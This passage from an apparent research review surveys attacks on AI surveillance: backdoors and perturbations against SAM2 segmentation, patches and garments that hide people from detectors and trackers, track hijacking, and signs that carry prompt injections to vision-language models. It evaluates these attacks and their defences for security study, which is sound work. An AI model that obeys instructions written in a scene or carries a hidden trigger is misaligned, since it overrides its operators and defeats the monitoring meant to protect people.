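Altering only the first frame can also be enough, although this failed earlier with DarkSAM. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, computed a separate perturbation for each video and added it only to the frame with the prompt, changing pixels by at most four grey levels. The average score of the largest SAM2.1 model on four collections fell from 87 to 22. It fell below 20 when the computation could also use later frames, but an attacker targeting a live stream would not have those frames yet. The damage lasts because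 the memory of the first frame stays in the memory bank throughout the video.

Their attack also steers SAM2 towards other objects that resemble the chosen one, so the mask may move from the burglar to a passer-by. The attacker needs access to the stream for only one frame, but must know which frame will carry the prompt and finish ten rounds of computation before the model receives it. This is much easier with recorded footage than with live video.

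### Training SAM to resist

Adversarial training of a model as large as SAM is expensive and can damage what the model has already learned. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, therefore adjusted only 512 numbers out of about 94 million parameters. They split the weights *W* of the last convolutional layers in the image encoder into three parts:

*W* = *U P V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain the patterns that a layer responds to, and *P* contains one number per pattern, which sets that pattern's strength. Training on attacked images changed only *P*, so the layers kept their patterns but gave less weight to those that the noise had disturbed. The table shows IoU under the strongest attack tested, which changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels, and on normal images with box prompts.

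| Image collection | Under attack: original SAM → trained SAM | Normal images: original SAM → trained SAM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4% → 35.0% | 87.1% → 80.9% |
| COCO | 5.9% → 29.6% | 78.8% → 64.2% |
| SA-1B | 8.1% → 36.0% | 94.0% → 74.0% |

A mask with an IoU of 35% is poor, but it contains at least 1,050 of the intruder's 3,000 pixels, so on average the alarm would still sound. The drawback is a less accurate mask on every normal day. With click prompts, however, the trained model was more accurate than the original on normal images from VOC and COCO, and slightly less accurate on SA-1B.

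These figures may overstate the protection, because Long and colleagues appear to have tested the trained model on images perturbed to attack the original SAM. An attacker who recomputed the perturbation for the trained model would probably do better.

Long and colleagues tested the defence only on the image model. Gebremedhin and colleagues later applied it to SAM2 against the version of their own attack that alters every frame. The attack lowered SAM2's tracking quality from 0.836 to 0.420 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence raised it to 0.515, and adding a second defence that gives less weight to uncertain memories raised it to 0.532. Together, the two defences recovered about a quarter of the loss.

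### A backdoor that empties the mask

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) presents an attack in which the attacker downloads SAM2, builds a backdoor into it and publishes the altered model for others to use. The attack requires no change to the video stream.

They first tried BadNet, a standard backdoor attack on image classifiers. They pasted a coloured 40 × 40 pixel square into 5% of the training frames, replaced those frames' correct masks with empty ones and trained SAM2 as usual. The trained model produced empty masks for only 3.5% of frames with the square when prompted with a click, and for none when prompted with a box. The unaltered model also produced empty masks for 2.1% of frames with click prompts, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

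To find out why, they compared the changes that frames with and without the trigger would make to the image encoder during training. These changes mostly pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of just under 0.3. The encoder was therefore learning much the same thing from both kinds of frame and did not develop a separate response to the trigger. The prompt also hindered the attack because it kept directing the decoder to the real object.

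BadVSFM separates the two kinds of frame in two stages. The first stage trains only the image encoder *f*, using an unpoisoned reference encoder *f*′, and minimises

‖*f*(triggered frame) − *f*′(target image)‖² + ‖*f*(clean frame) − *f*′(clean frame)‖²

The first term pulls the features of every triggered frame towards those of one image the attacker has chosen. The second keeps the features of clean frames as they were. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to output an empty mask for the triggered features, whatever the prompt. Its output for clean frames stays close to that of the reference model. Training took 167 minutes on a server with eight graphics processors, compared with 98 minutes for ordinary training.

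Both stages are necessary. With click prompts, the second stage alone emptied the mask in 3.9% of triggered frames. The first stage alone emptied it in 94.4%, but the IoU on clean video fell to 39%, so a buyer would soon notice a problem. Together, the two stages emptied it in 93.0%, with an IoU of 56% on clean video.

The best results came from a faint texture in the corner of the frame instead of a solid square. The table gives the results on DAVIS, where 5% of the training frames contained the trigger.

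| Prompt | Triggered frames with an empty mask | IoU on clean video: normal → backdoored model | J&F on clean video: normal → backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 95.3% | 64.2% → 59.6% | 52.6 → 41.1 |
| Box | 94.1% | 90.2% → 84.6% | 72.9 → 58.3 |
| Mask | 66.1% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 74.0 → 64.3 |

Zhang and colleagues count a success only when the mask contains no pixels, which is stricter than the intrusion rule requires. The box row is the most relevant to surveillance because a detector would normally supply boxes. A finished mask gives SAM2 more information about the object, which makes the backdoor less reliable.

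They say that the backdoor largely preserves normal performance. This is true of IoU, but J&F, the average of IoU and outline accuracy, fell more noticeably. The figures for click prompts imply that outline accuracy fell from about 41% to 23%. A buyer who compared the backdoored model with the original on the same footage would have a good chance of noticing. But poisoned training with the ordinary method reduced the scores about as much, so the two-stage method did no extra harm to performance.

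The test videos contained the trigger in every frame. In a real yard, SAM2 might store several clean memories of an intruder before the trigger comes into view. The published results don't show whether the mask would still disappear in that case.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to four variants of SAM2, including EdgeTAM and SAM2Long, with similar success. In separate work, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted a different backdoor to the original SAM and found high success rates for all three attacks it tested.

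### Leaves, cones and baseballs

A coloured square in the corner of the picture is easy to add digitally, but an intruder would need a physical object. Zhang and colleagues trained separate backdoors triggered by a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball. With click prompts, the leaf emptied the mask in 93.7% of frames, the cone in 91.3% and the baseball in 92.2%.

They describe these triggers as physical, but they generated the objects digitally and inserted them into existing videos rather than filming real ones. Their test of filming conditions, which used the coloured square, gives some idea of how a physical trigger might perform. The success rate with click prompts started at 91.8% and barely changed in darker images. It fell to 73.8% when motion blurred part of the frame, to 76.4% when the trigger was half its normal size, and to 68.1% when three quarters of the trigger was covered. Strong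 image compression raised the success rate to 98.0%. Compression can erase a faint adversarial perturbation, so in this respect a backdoor is better suited to an ordinary camera than such a perturbation is.

An attacker would do better with a trigger object that looks harmless but seldom appears at the site. In a yard full of leaves, a leaf trigger would keep emptying masks when no attacker was present, and staff would probably replace the model.

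### Trying to remove the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested five existing defences against the version with the coloured square. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. Pruning removes parts of a layer that may contain it. Spectral Signatures looks for statistical traces of poisoned data, and STRIP alters inputs and flags those whose output hardly changes. PGBD tries to correct the model's internal features.

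| Defence | Success with click | Success with box | Success with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% |

Fine-tuning's failure to remove the backdoor is the most worrying, because companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own footage anyway. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more reliable with both click and box prompts. It also raised the model's IoU on clean video from 56% to 78% with click prompts, so a company that tested the model with clicks would see it improve. With box prompts, the IoU fell from 85% to 80%.

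Most of these defences come from work on image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues did not adapt them thoroughly to video segmentation. A defence designed for SAM2 might do better.

### Who could carry out each attack

UAP-SAM2 suits an attacker who can alter the video before it reaches the model, such as an insider or someone who has hacked the recorder. The attacker in BadVSFM supplies the model and may never visit the site.

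| | UAP-SAM2 | BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The video stream, for as long as the attack lasts | The model's weights, before the owner installs them |
| Knowledge | The model's parameters, which Meta has published for SAM2 | The same public parameters, and a set of videos with masks |
| At the scene | Nothing | The trigger has to be in view |
| Reach | The streams the attacker can alter | Every site that installs the model |
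| End of the attack | The owner shuts the attacker out of the stream | The owner replaces the model |

Signed video can protect against the first attack if the attacker adds the perturbation between the camera and the signature check. It doesn't protect against the second, the backdoor, because the video is genuine. However, an attacker who plants a backdoor can't make a particular shop or railway use the altered model, unless they are an insider who can replace a file on the analysis server.

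Builders of surveillance systems do use models trained by others. The college system described earlier, for example, ran on weights published by its models' developers. Zhang and colleagues note that suppliers often publish a model's weights but not its training videos, for privacy or copyright reasons, so users can't search the data for triggers.

Attackers have used public model collections to distribute harmful files, but no case involving backdoored surveillance models is known. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an incident called nullifAI on Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models. The files involved were in a format that can run an attacker's program on the computer that loads the model. A safer format, SafeTensors, prevents this by storing only the model's numbers. But a backdoor like BadVSFM is contained in those numbers, so SafeTensors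 would not remove it.

Hugging Face has also introduced digital signatures for models and automatic scans for vulnerabilities. Few publishers use the signatures so far, and platforms have no common standard for checking that a model is intact. A signature can confirm that a copy of SAM2 is the one Meta released. But if an unknown developer publishes a version adapted to night footage, a signature can confirm only that the file came from that developer, who may be the attacker.

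## Hiding people from detectors and trackers

The printed patches tested against segmentation mostly changed the labels around them. That local effect is enough to attack an object detector that looks for people, because an intruder can carry the pattern on their body. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a person holding a printed board about 40 cm square could go undetected by YOLOv2, a fast detector of the time. Earlier printed attacks had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas a single pattern for hiding people has to work across differences in build, clothing and pose.

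A surveillance system usually also has a tracker, which can maintain a person's identity through frames where the detector misses them. Later attacks were therefore designed to hide a person for many frames in a row or to confuse the tracker.

### Lowering the detector's confidence

YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and proposes five candidate boxes for each cell. An image of 416 × 416 pixels has 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidates. Each candidate has an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for each class, such as person or car. The patch has to suppress every candidate that covers the person, because the person is still detected if even one remains.

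Thys and colleagues searched for the patch with the lowest loss

*L* = *α L*(print) + *β L*(smooth) + *L*(object)

*L*(object) is the highest objectness score in the image. *L*(print) measures how far each patch pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. *L*(smooth) discourages fine noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights *α* and *β* balance the three terms. The researchers computed the patch in the usual way, by pasting drafts onto people in many photographs.

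| Pattern pasted on the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Patch that lowers the "person" score | 78% |
| Patch that lowers the product of both scores | 39% |
| Patch that lowers objectness | 26% |

The 100% is true by definition, because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the correct answer. The noise patch shows that covering part of the body accounts for 13 percentage points of the fall. Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one of these patches came to resemble a teddy bear.

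All these figures come from digital tests. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the printed board and found that it worked quite well in the right position, but they gave no success rate. Their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### Why one missed frame rarely hides anyone

An alarm rule that requires ten detections in a row would be a poor defence against this patch. If the detector had an independent 26% chance of finding the person in each frame, the alarm would take about nine hours to sound at 25 frames a second. A tracker tolerates far more missed detections than this rule does.

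Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. For each track, a Kalman filter, a method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, stores a position and a velocity. The tracker then repeats four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked box should be in the new frame.
2. It pairs predicted boxes with detected ones according to their IoU.
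3. It corrects the position and velocity of each matched track. The correction is larger if the system trusts its detector more.
4. It keeps an unmatched track for a limited time and continues to predict its position.

Trackers commonly keep an unmatched track for two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second. A new track counts only after six detections in a row, which filters out brief false detections. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, accepts a match at an IoU of 30% or more, according to *Multi-resolution Rescored ByteTrack for Video Object Detection on Ultra-low-power Embedded Systems* (2024).

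In the fenced yard, the walker's box is 24 pixels wide and moves two pixels to the right in each frame. Suppose the detector misses the walker twice:

| Frame | Predicted left edge | Detected left edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 612 | The boxes match |
| 2 | 614 | None | The tracker keeps the track |
| 3 | 616 | None | The tracker keeps the track |
| 4 | 618 | 619 | The IoU is 92%, so the identity stays the same |

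A change of movement during the gap can break the track much sooner. If the walker stops just as the detector begins to fail, the predicted box keeps moving. When it is 12 pixels from the walker, the IoU is 33% and the boxes still match, but at 14 pixels the IoU is 26% and they don't. Seven frames are therefore enough for the tracker to lose the walker's identity.

If the walker keeps moving steadily, the patch would have to hide them for 60 frames in a row. At the 26% detection rate, with independent failures, such a run would take about five months on average to occur. Jia and colleagues say the attack needs a success rate above 98%, since 59 successes in 60 frames are not enough. But an attack that succeeds on a random 98.3% of frames has only a 36% chance of hiding someone for any particular run of 60.

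An intruder who wears the pattern from the moment they enter the view has an easier task, because the tracker needs six detections in a row to start a track. At the same detection rate, that would take 132 seconds on average. Some trackers also use weak detections. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, explains that ByteTrack matches high-scoring detections first and low-scoring ones in a separate step afterwards. A patch that reduces a person's score from 0.9 to 0.3 may therefore fail to break an existing track.

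### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues exploited the tracker's predictions. Their attack briefly removes the true box and creates a false one slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and calculates a wrong velocity from it. By the time the attack stops, the predicted position is already moving away from the real object.

A simplified tracker that trusts each detection completely would behave like this in the yard:

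| Frame | Predicted left edge | Detected left edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 602 (false) | The IoU is 41%, so the track turns left at eight pixels a frame |
| 2 | 594 | 614 (true) | The IoU is 9%, so the boxes don't match |
| 7 | 554 | 624 (true) | The walker receives a new identity after six detections |
| 61 | 122 | 732 (true) | The tracker deletes the old track |

For two seconds, the system follows a person who isn't there. A real Kalman filter gives some weight to its prediction, so the attack usually needs more than one frame. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time when it altered three. An attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time with three frames.

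The researchers tested the attack digitally on cars in 20 driving clips, which they selected by hand from 100. The attack worked best when the false direction differed sharply from the real one. The researchers expected it to work with printed patches but did not test this.

Hijacking does little to hide an intruder, who is missing from the tracker's output for only about 0.2 seconds. An intrusion rule would still fire once the new track began. Hijacking does more damage to rules and records that depend on identity. For example, a rule against loitering for 60 seconds never fires if the person gets a new track number every 50 seconds, and a later search for the first number finds only part of their route.

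The target's old number can also be transferred to someone else. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) distinguishes this from hijacking, in which the target gets a new number. Its attack relies on the paths that people or objects take in front of the camera and doesn't alter the detector's input, so making the detector more resistant to patches would not prevent it.

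### AdvSerial and long gaps in detection

Most patch designers count the frames in which an attack succeeds, whether or not they are consecutive. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to keep a person undetected for as many consecutive frames as possible. They also computed the pattern using walking figures rendered from above, because surveillance cameras usually hang higher than the cameras in earlier experiments.

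Their loss gives a frame more weight the longer the person has been hidden. In a simple version, a frame's weight is one plus the number of hidden frames just before it, and the loss is the share of the total weight on frames where the person is visible. Suppose the pattern hides someone in seven of eight frames. If they are visible only in the first, the loss is 1/29, or 3%. If they are visible only in the fifth, it is 5/21, or 24%. An ordinary average would be 1/8 in both cases, although only in the first is the person hidden for seven frames in a row.

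Huang and colleagues simulated a road junction with a camera 4.5 metres above the ground and measured the longest gap in detection. With YOLO-v2, the median was about 11 frames (0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second) and the maximum about 29 (1.2 seconds). Both are well short of the 60 frames that a tracker with the common setting would wait before deleting a track.

The researchers also tested their pattern against four trackers, apparently on the same kind of simulated footage. They compared the pattern with ordinary clothes and with AdvReal, their own earlier attack.

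| Tracker | Attack success: ordinary clothes / AdvReal / AdvSerial | Longest gap in frames: ordinary clothes / AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 8% / 29% / 57% | 10 / 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8% / 61% / 89% | 8 / 47 |
| QDTrack | 15% / 37% / 29% | 13 / 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% / 5% / 6% | 6 / 8 |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend on the boxes they receive from a detector, and both lost the person for long periods. QDTrack also learns how people look from frame to frame, and its longest gap in tracking didn't grow. AdvReal even had a higher success rate against it than AdvSerial did. SiamRPN++ compares each frame with a stored picture of its target and doesn't use a person detector, so the pattern hardly affected it. It can't replace a detector, though, because something first has to point out the person to follow.

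The attack worked against ByteTrack even though that tracker uses low-scoring boxes. Huang and colleagues explain that their pattern pushed the scores below even ByteTrack's lower threshold. They also found 2.1 identity changes per sequence, compared with 1.0 for ordinary clothes, so the attack both hid people and split their tracks.

For a physical test, Huang and colleagues printed the pattern on garments and filmed them with a Hikvision surveillance camera mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. YOLO-v5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 real images, or about 75%. Its average confidence fell from 84% to 39%.

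The detector found a standing wearer in 9% of cases and a walking one in 36%, probably because moving arms cover the pattern and expose a recognisable body shape. An intruder normally has to walk, so the 36% rate matters more than the average. The physical tests did not measure how long a tracker lost the person.

### Changing the background of a video

An attacker who can alter the video stream doesn't need special clothes to hide people. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) adds a universal perturbation to video from a static camera. The perturbation mostly changes the background, where a fixed pattern is less conspicuous than noise that appears to follow a moving person.

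Each colour channel of the perturbation is a grid of numbers, which can be written as a sum of simple patterns of rows and columns. The attack's loss penalised the total strength of those patterns, known as the nuclear norm. This penalty favours a few broad structures over scattered dots. The attack targeted Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outputs a mask for each object.

The detector drew only 6% as many boxes on the attacked video as on the original for PETS 2009, a collection of surveillance footage, and 19% as many for footage of a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan. If it found a person in a random 6% of frames at 30 frames a second, a tracker that drops a track after 60 consecutive frames without a detection would lose the person after 22 seconds on average. This attack therefore threatens a tracker far more than the board of Thys and colleagues does.

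But Jacob and colleagues computed the perturbation from the frames of the clip they attacked. An intruder tampering with live video would need a perturbation that works on people who have not yet appeared, and the researchers did not report testing this. They also left attacks on trackers to future work.

### Clothes that work in visible and infrared light

Ordinary printed patterns may not show up on the thermal cameras that many sites use at night. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made clothing that evades thermal detectors from several angles. It also worked on detectors they had not used to design it. The clothing alone still leaves the wearer visible to an ordinary camera.

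Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, then combined both effects in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They tested a shirt and trousers with areas that affect visible-light and thermal cameras differently. The average success rate was 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% with real clothes. Five volunteers took part, viewed from every side at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

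The clothing's success rate depended on how the system used its visible and thermal images. The clothing defeated detectors that merge the images, the features computed from them, or the finished detections in 74% to 79% of cases. When a separate detector processed each image, it defeated the visible one in 61% of cases and the thermal one in 64%.

If either of two separate detectors can raise the alarm, an attack has to fool both in the same frame, so the pair offers more protection than those numbers indicate. Based on the averages, both failed together in 26% to 61% of frames, or in 39% if the failures were independent. Each detector also missed people in ordinary clothes in about 10% of cases.

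Zhu and colleagues took one pair of images per second from their videos, which is enough to estimate an average but not to tell whether a detector missed someone for 60 frames in a row.

In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a black T-shirt that looks plain until the wearer turns on its heating, which makes a pattern appear within 50 seconds. They report a success rate above 80% in real scenes such as a shopping mall and a lift. Their patches succeeded only 38% to 54% of the time in digital tests on one set of visible-light images, so the filmed scenes may have been easier. The shirt would not attract attention before the wearer reaches the camera, but a guard could notice the pattern afterwards.

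Digital and simulated results are easy to confuse with results from real clothes, so the table separates them.

| Attack | Digital or simulated result | Result with a physical object |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, board | 26% of people still detected | Filmed, but no success rate |
| Jia and colleagues, hijacking | Nearly 100% success with three frames | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, clothing | 90% success on YOLO-v2 | 75% success on YOLO-v5 |
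| Jacob and colleagues, background | 6% to 19% of boxes left on two collections | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, visible and thermal clothing | 99.6% success | 71.0% success |
| Long and colleagues, heated T-shirt | 38% to 54% on one visible collection, 80% to 89% on one infrared collection | Above 80% success |

### Distance, viewing angle and the camera

A small patch quickly becomes too small to resolve as it gets farther from the camera. Huang and colleagues used a camera with an 87.6° horizontal field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, so a 40 cm board spans about 80 pixels at 5 metres and 13 at 30 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to 416 pixels wide for the detector, those widths fall to about 17 and 3 pixels.

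Many published tests are done at close range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, closer than most surveillance cameras get to a person. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) found that the success rate dropped to 71% when the camera moved from 4 metres to 6. The heated T-shirt worked up to 30 metres. Beyond that, its visible pattern became too small and blurred, but the shirt still worked in infrared.

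Distance can also help the attacker. People are harder to detect when they appear smaller in the image, and an attacker can exploit this with a pattern that covers most of the body. In outdoor tests by Huang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN was fairly reliable at close range but failed more often at medium and long distances.

Patches also fail when the camera sees them from the side or when part of the pattern is out of view, according to *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). The heated T-shirt worked at angles within 35°. Covering the whole garment with the pattern helps, but the AdvSerial patterns for YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 almost never worked from a few directions behind the wearer.

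Evidence about steep camera angles is contradictory. Huang and colleagues recommend mounting cameras at more than 45° because the wearer's head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. But in one of their simulations, the attack almost always succeeded at angles up to 60°, and its success rate dropped to 57% only between 80° and 90°. In another, at a fixed 60°, it succeeded in only 29% to 46% of cases in sunny weather. The choice of simulator evidently matters, so an installer shouldn't rely on the angle alone.

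*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested physical patches by attaching them to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. The patches had worked digitally, but the researchers found no frame in which they worked as intended.

Each camera model also has its own lens, sensor, sharpening and compression, any of which can alter a pattern. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera changes. The clothing tests above provide little evidence that their patterns would work across surveillance cameras. One group used a single model of surveillance camera, another used a phone with a thermal camera, and the third used a drone camera. None compared several surveillance cameras under the same conditions.

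How well a pattern hides people also depends on the detector. Patterns that Huang and colleagues computed for YOLO-v2 reduced the share of people found by YOLO-v8n to 64%, but YOLO-v12n, the newest detector they tested, still found 92%. Their results conflict on how well patterns transfer to Faster R-CNN. The success rate is 79% in one comparison, but in another it is at most 30% for patterns computed on any of the YOLO models.

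### Defences and how they fail

Patch detectors such as NapGuard look for the pattern instead of the person. On real images, NapGuard flagged T-SEA, an earlier attack, in 378 of 525 cases, the pattern of Thys and colleagues in 133, and AdvSerial in one. Repeated patches often have sharp edges between them, which NapGuard can detect, and Huang and colleagues designed AdvSerial to avoid such edges.

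Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences against their clothing for evading visible-light and thermal detection, including adversarial training and three methods designed to protect object detectors from adversarial patches. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences on a common benchmark but left patterns printed on clothes for future work.

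Using several cameras can help detect a person from angles where the pattern works poorly. If the clothing hid its wearer from each camera in 75% of frames, independently of the others, two cameras would both miss the person in 56% of frames and three would all miss them in 42%. But cameras that run the same detector and film the same side of the garment will tend to miss the person in the same frames. A camera filming the opposite side should help more, because the pattern is less reliable from behind. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras but did not test them.

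A site with visible and thermal cameras can also alert an operator when their detectors disagree, for example when the thermal detector reports a person where the visible one finds nothing. The software doesn't have to decide which is right. This works against a pattern that affects only one kind of camera, but fails when clothing fools both. Weather or misaligned cameras could also cause false alerts.

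Checking detections across successive frames has had mixed results against these attacks. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, a driving system that combines several cameras and successive frames. It missed 36% of people in ordinary conditions and 66% under AdvSerial. AdvReal had no effect, but an adversarial T-shirt pattern from 2020 raised the miss rate to 65%, so AdvSerial's emphasis on continuous gaps in detection gave it almost no advantage against this system.

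A simpler check could flag any track that ends in the middle of an open yard, since a person can't vanish there. It would also flag someone who steps behind a parked van, and it can't detect an intruder whose track never began. Huang and colleagues have not tested their pattern against software that checks for suspicious breaks in tracks.

Better measurements would make these defences easier to compare. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the longest time a pedestrian stays completely undetected. Its physical test used a patch on a sheet of A4 paper, worn by someone standing still and facing an approaching camera. The same measurement with people walking past a fixed camera would be more useful to a surveillance operator, especially if it included the tracker and the alarm rule.

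### Use outside experiments

There is no documented case of someone using an adversarial patch or garment to evade a deployed surveillance system. Dela Cruz and colleagues survey attacks on detection, tracking and infrared cameras, and all their examples come from research. Long and colleagues report that privacy advocates increasingly wear such patterns as anti-surveillance fashion. This shows interest in avoiding cameras but is not evidence that the patterns work against a particular camera's detector.

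The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to hide from a detector, because alert logs, such as those from the Paris trial, omit anyone the software missed. An operator reviewing the footage later might see someone in a boldly patterned shirt and not recognize it as an attempt to evade detection.

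## Text in the scene that misleads vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and a written question and answers in words, so an operator can ask whether a clip shows a fight without training a new detector. VLMs can also read text in images, so an attacker can try to mislead one with a printed sign instead of a pattern computed for a particular detector. In physical prompt injection, text in the scene changes the model's answer as if it were part of the operator's instructions. The attacker needs to put the text where the camera can see it but doesn't need access to the video stream.

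### Checking alarms and describing footage

The chip maker NVIDIA offers surveillance software in two designs, described in its *Alert Verification*. In the first, a detector finds objects, a tracker follows them and rules raise a candidate alert. A vision-language model (VLM) then examines a short clip and confirms or rejects the alert. In the second, called Real-Time Alerts, the VLM replaces the detector, examining the stream in successive chunks and raising alerts itself.

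The first design needs less computing power because the VLM runs only after something triggers a rule. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance* reports an average delay of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds with a fast detector and 5 to 10 seconds with the default detector, which finds objects from written descriptions.

In the first design, the detector still raises a candidate alert, but a misleading sign may cause the VLM to reject it as false. The software stores candidate incidents separately from verified ones, so an investigator could still find the rejected alert later. In the second design, there may be no earlier alert to find.

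Milestone Systems, a Danish maker of video management software, added a vision-language model (VLM) to its XProtect product in December 2025. The company's *Milestone Launches Vision Language Model (VLM)* (2025) describes a tool that supplements detection by summarising a clip in writing when an operator asks or an existing alarm triggers it. Milestone trained the model for traffic video and named Genoa and Dubuque, Iowa, as interested customers. It also cited early reports that the tool could reduce operators' false-alarm fatigue by up to 30%.

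The research prototype *VESSI* sends one video frame per second to a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question. Its developers tested four small models on real crime footage and checked the answers against 5,909 frames that people had labelled. Such models can miss much of a crime even when nobody is trying to fool them. Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for 25% of the frames in which the crime was recognisable and for 6% of the others. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for 95% of the recognisable frames, but also for 82% of the others.

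In *VESSI*, only the answer "yes" raises an alert, so an answer that the software can't interpret raises none. With one wording of the question, the model LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. A sign that made the model output an unrelated word would prevent an alert just as well as one that made it deny that a crime was happening.

### A sign addressed to the model

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows only the public name of the model or system. The attacker can't see the user's questions, send test images or inspect the model, but can put an ordinary object with text on it in front of the camera.

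VLMs can be more likely to follow an instruction in an image when it addresses them by name. Ling and colleagues told four VLMs that they were called Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture that also contained an instruction to answer "No". Two models followed the instruction when it mentioned no name, none did when it was addressed to Bob, and all four did when it was addressed to Nova.

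The attack builds on this in three steps:

1. A language model writes about 100 candidate instructions that include the system's name and the answer the attacker wants.
2. The attacker's computer pastes each candidate into simulated scenes at random positions, sizes and angles. A public VLM tries to read it, and the attacker keeps the candidate that it reads most reliably.
3. A second public model estimates which parts of the scene attract the most attention, and the attacker puts the sign in one of them.

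The score in the second step is the cross-entropy summed over the words or word fragments on the sign. If the reading model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 to three correct words, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9. A lower score is better, so the method favours short signs because it adds the terms without dividing by their number.

Ling and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, in simulated streets and buildings. The models answered questions about the scene, planned tasks and gave directions. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen word. Most success rates were between 70% and 98%. Attacks with signs succeeded against Claude 3.5 Haiku in only 16% to 35% of cases, possibly because it was worse at reading text in pictures.

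The models that Ling and colleagues tested are old by late 2026, and the test favored the attack because every system had been told its name and every sign used that name. A surveillance VLM may have no name. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026), for example, tells the model that it is a security analyst monitoring footage and asks for a one-word answer. Ling and colleagues did not establish whether a sign addressed to such a role works as well as one that uses a name.

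### Distance, angle and light

For the physical tests, Ling and colleagues put printed text in front of a small camera-equipped vehicle and asked six of the models for navigation decisions. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six.

| Condition | Easier for the attacker | Harder for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 metre: 81% to 99% | 5 metres: 5% to 36% |
| Viewing angle | Straight on: 67% to 99% | 60° to the side: 3% to 31% |
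| Light | Day: 61% to 100% | Night: 55% to 97% |
| Blur from the vehicle's movement | Smooth floor: 67% to 99% | Rough grass: 25% to 55% |

Distance and viewing angle affected the attack, but darkness made little difference. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. In these tests, that claim holds at angles up to 20° but clearly not at 60°.

Distance and viewing angle both make a sign harder for a surveillance camera to read. Suppose a camera is mounted three metres higher than a sign that a burglar holds upright. The sign is always at least three metres from the camera, and at exactly three metres it is directly below and edge-on. The camera looks down on the sign at 37° from five metres away and at 49° from four metres. The burglar could tilt the sign or lay a large one on the ground, but a guard would be more likely to notice either.

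Larger letters can make up for distance. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco rendered harmful requests as images and found that four VLMs began to read them reliably at a font size of about 8 to 10 pixels. On the camera that Huang and colleagues used to test their clothing, text 10 pixels high would be 5 cm tall at 5 metres and 30 cm tall at 30 metres. If the software halves the resolution before running the VLM, the letters have to be twice as tall. These are rough estimates, since the Cisco experiment used black text on a plain white background. Heavy blur reduced the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.4% to 0.7%, so a poor camera may offer some accidental protection.

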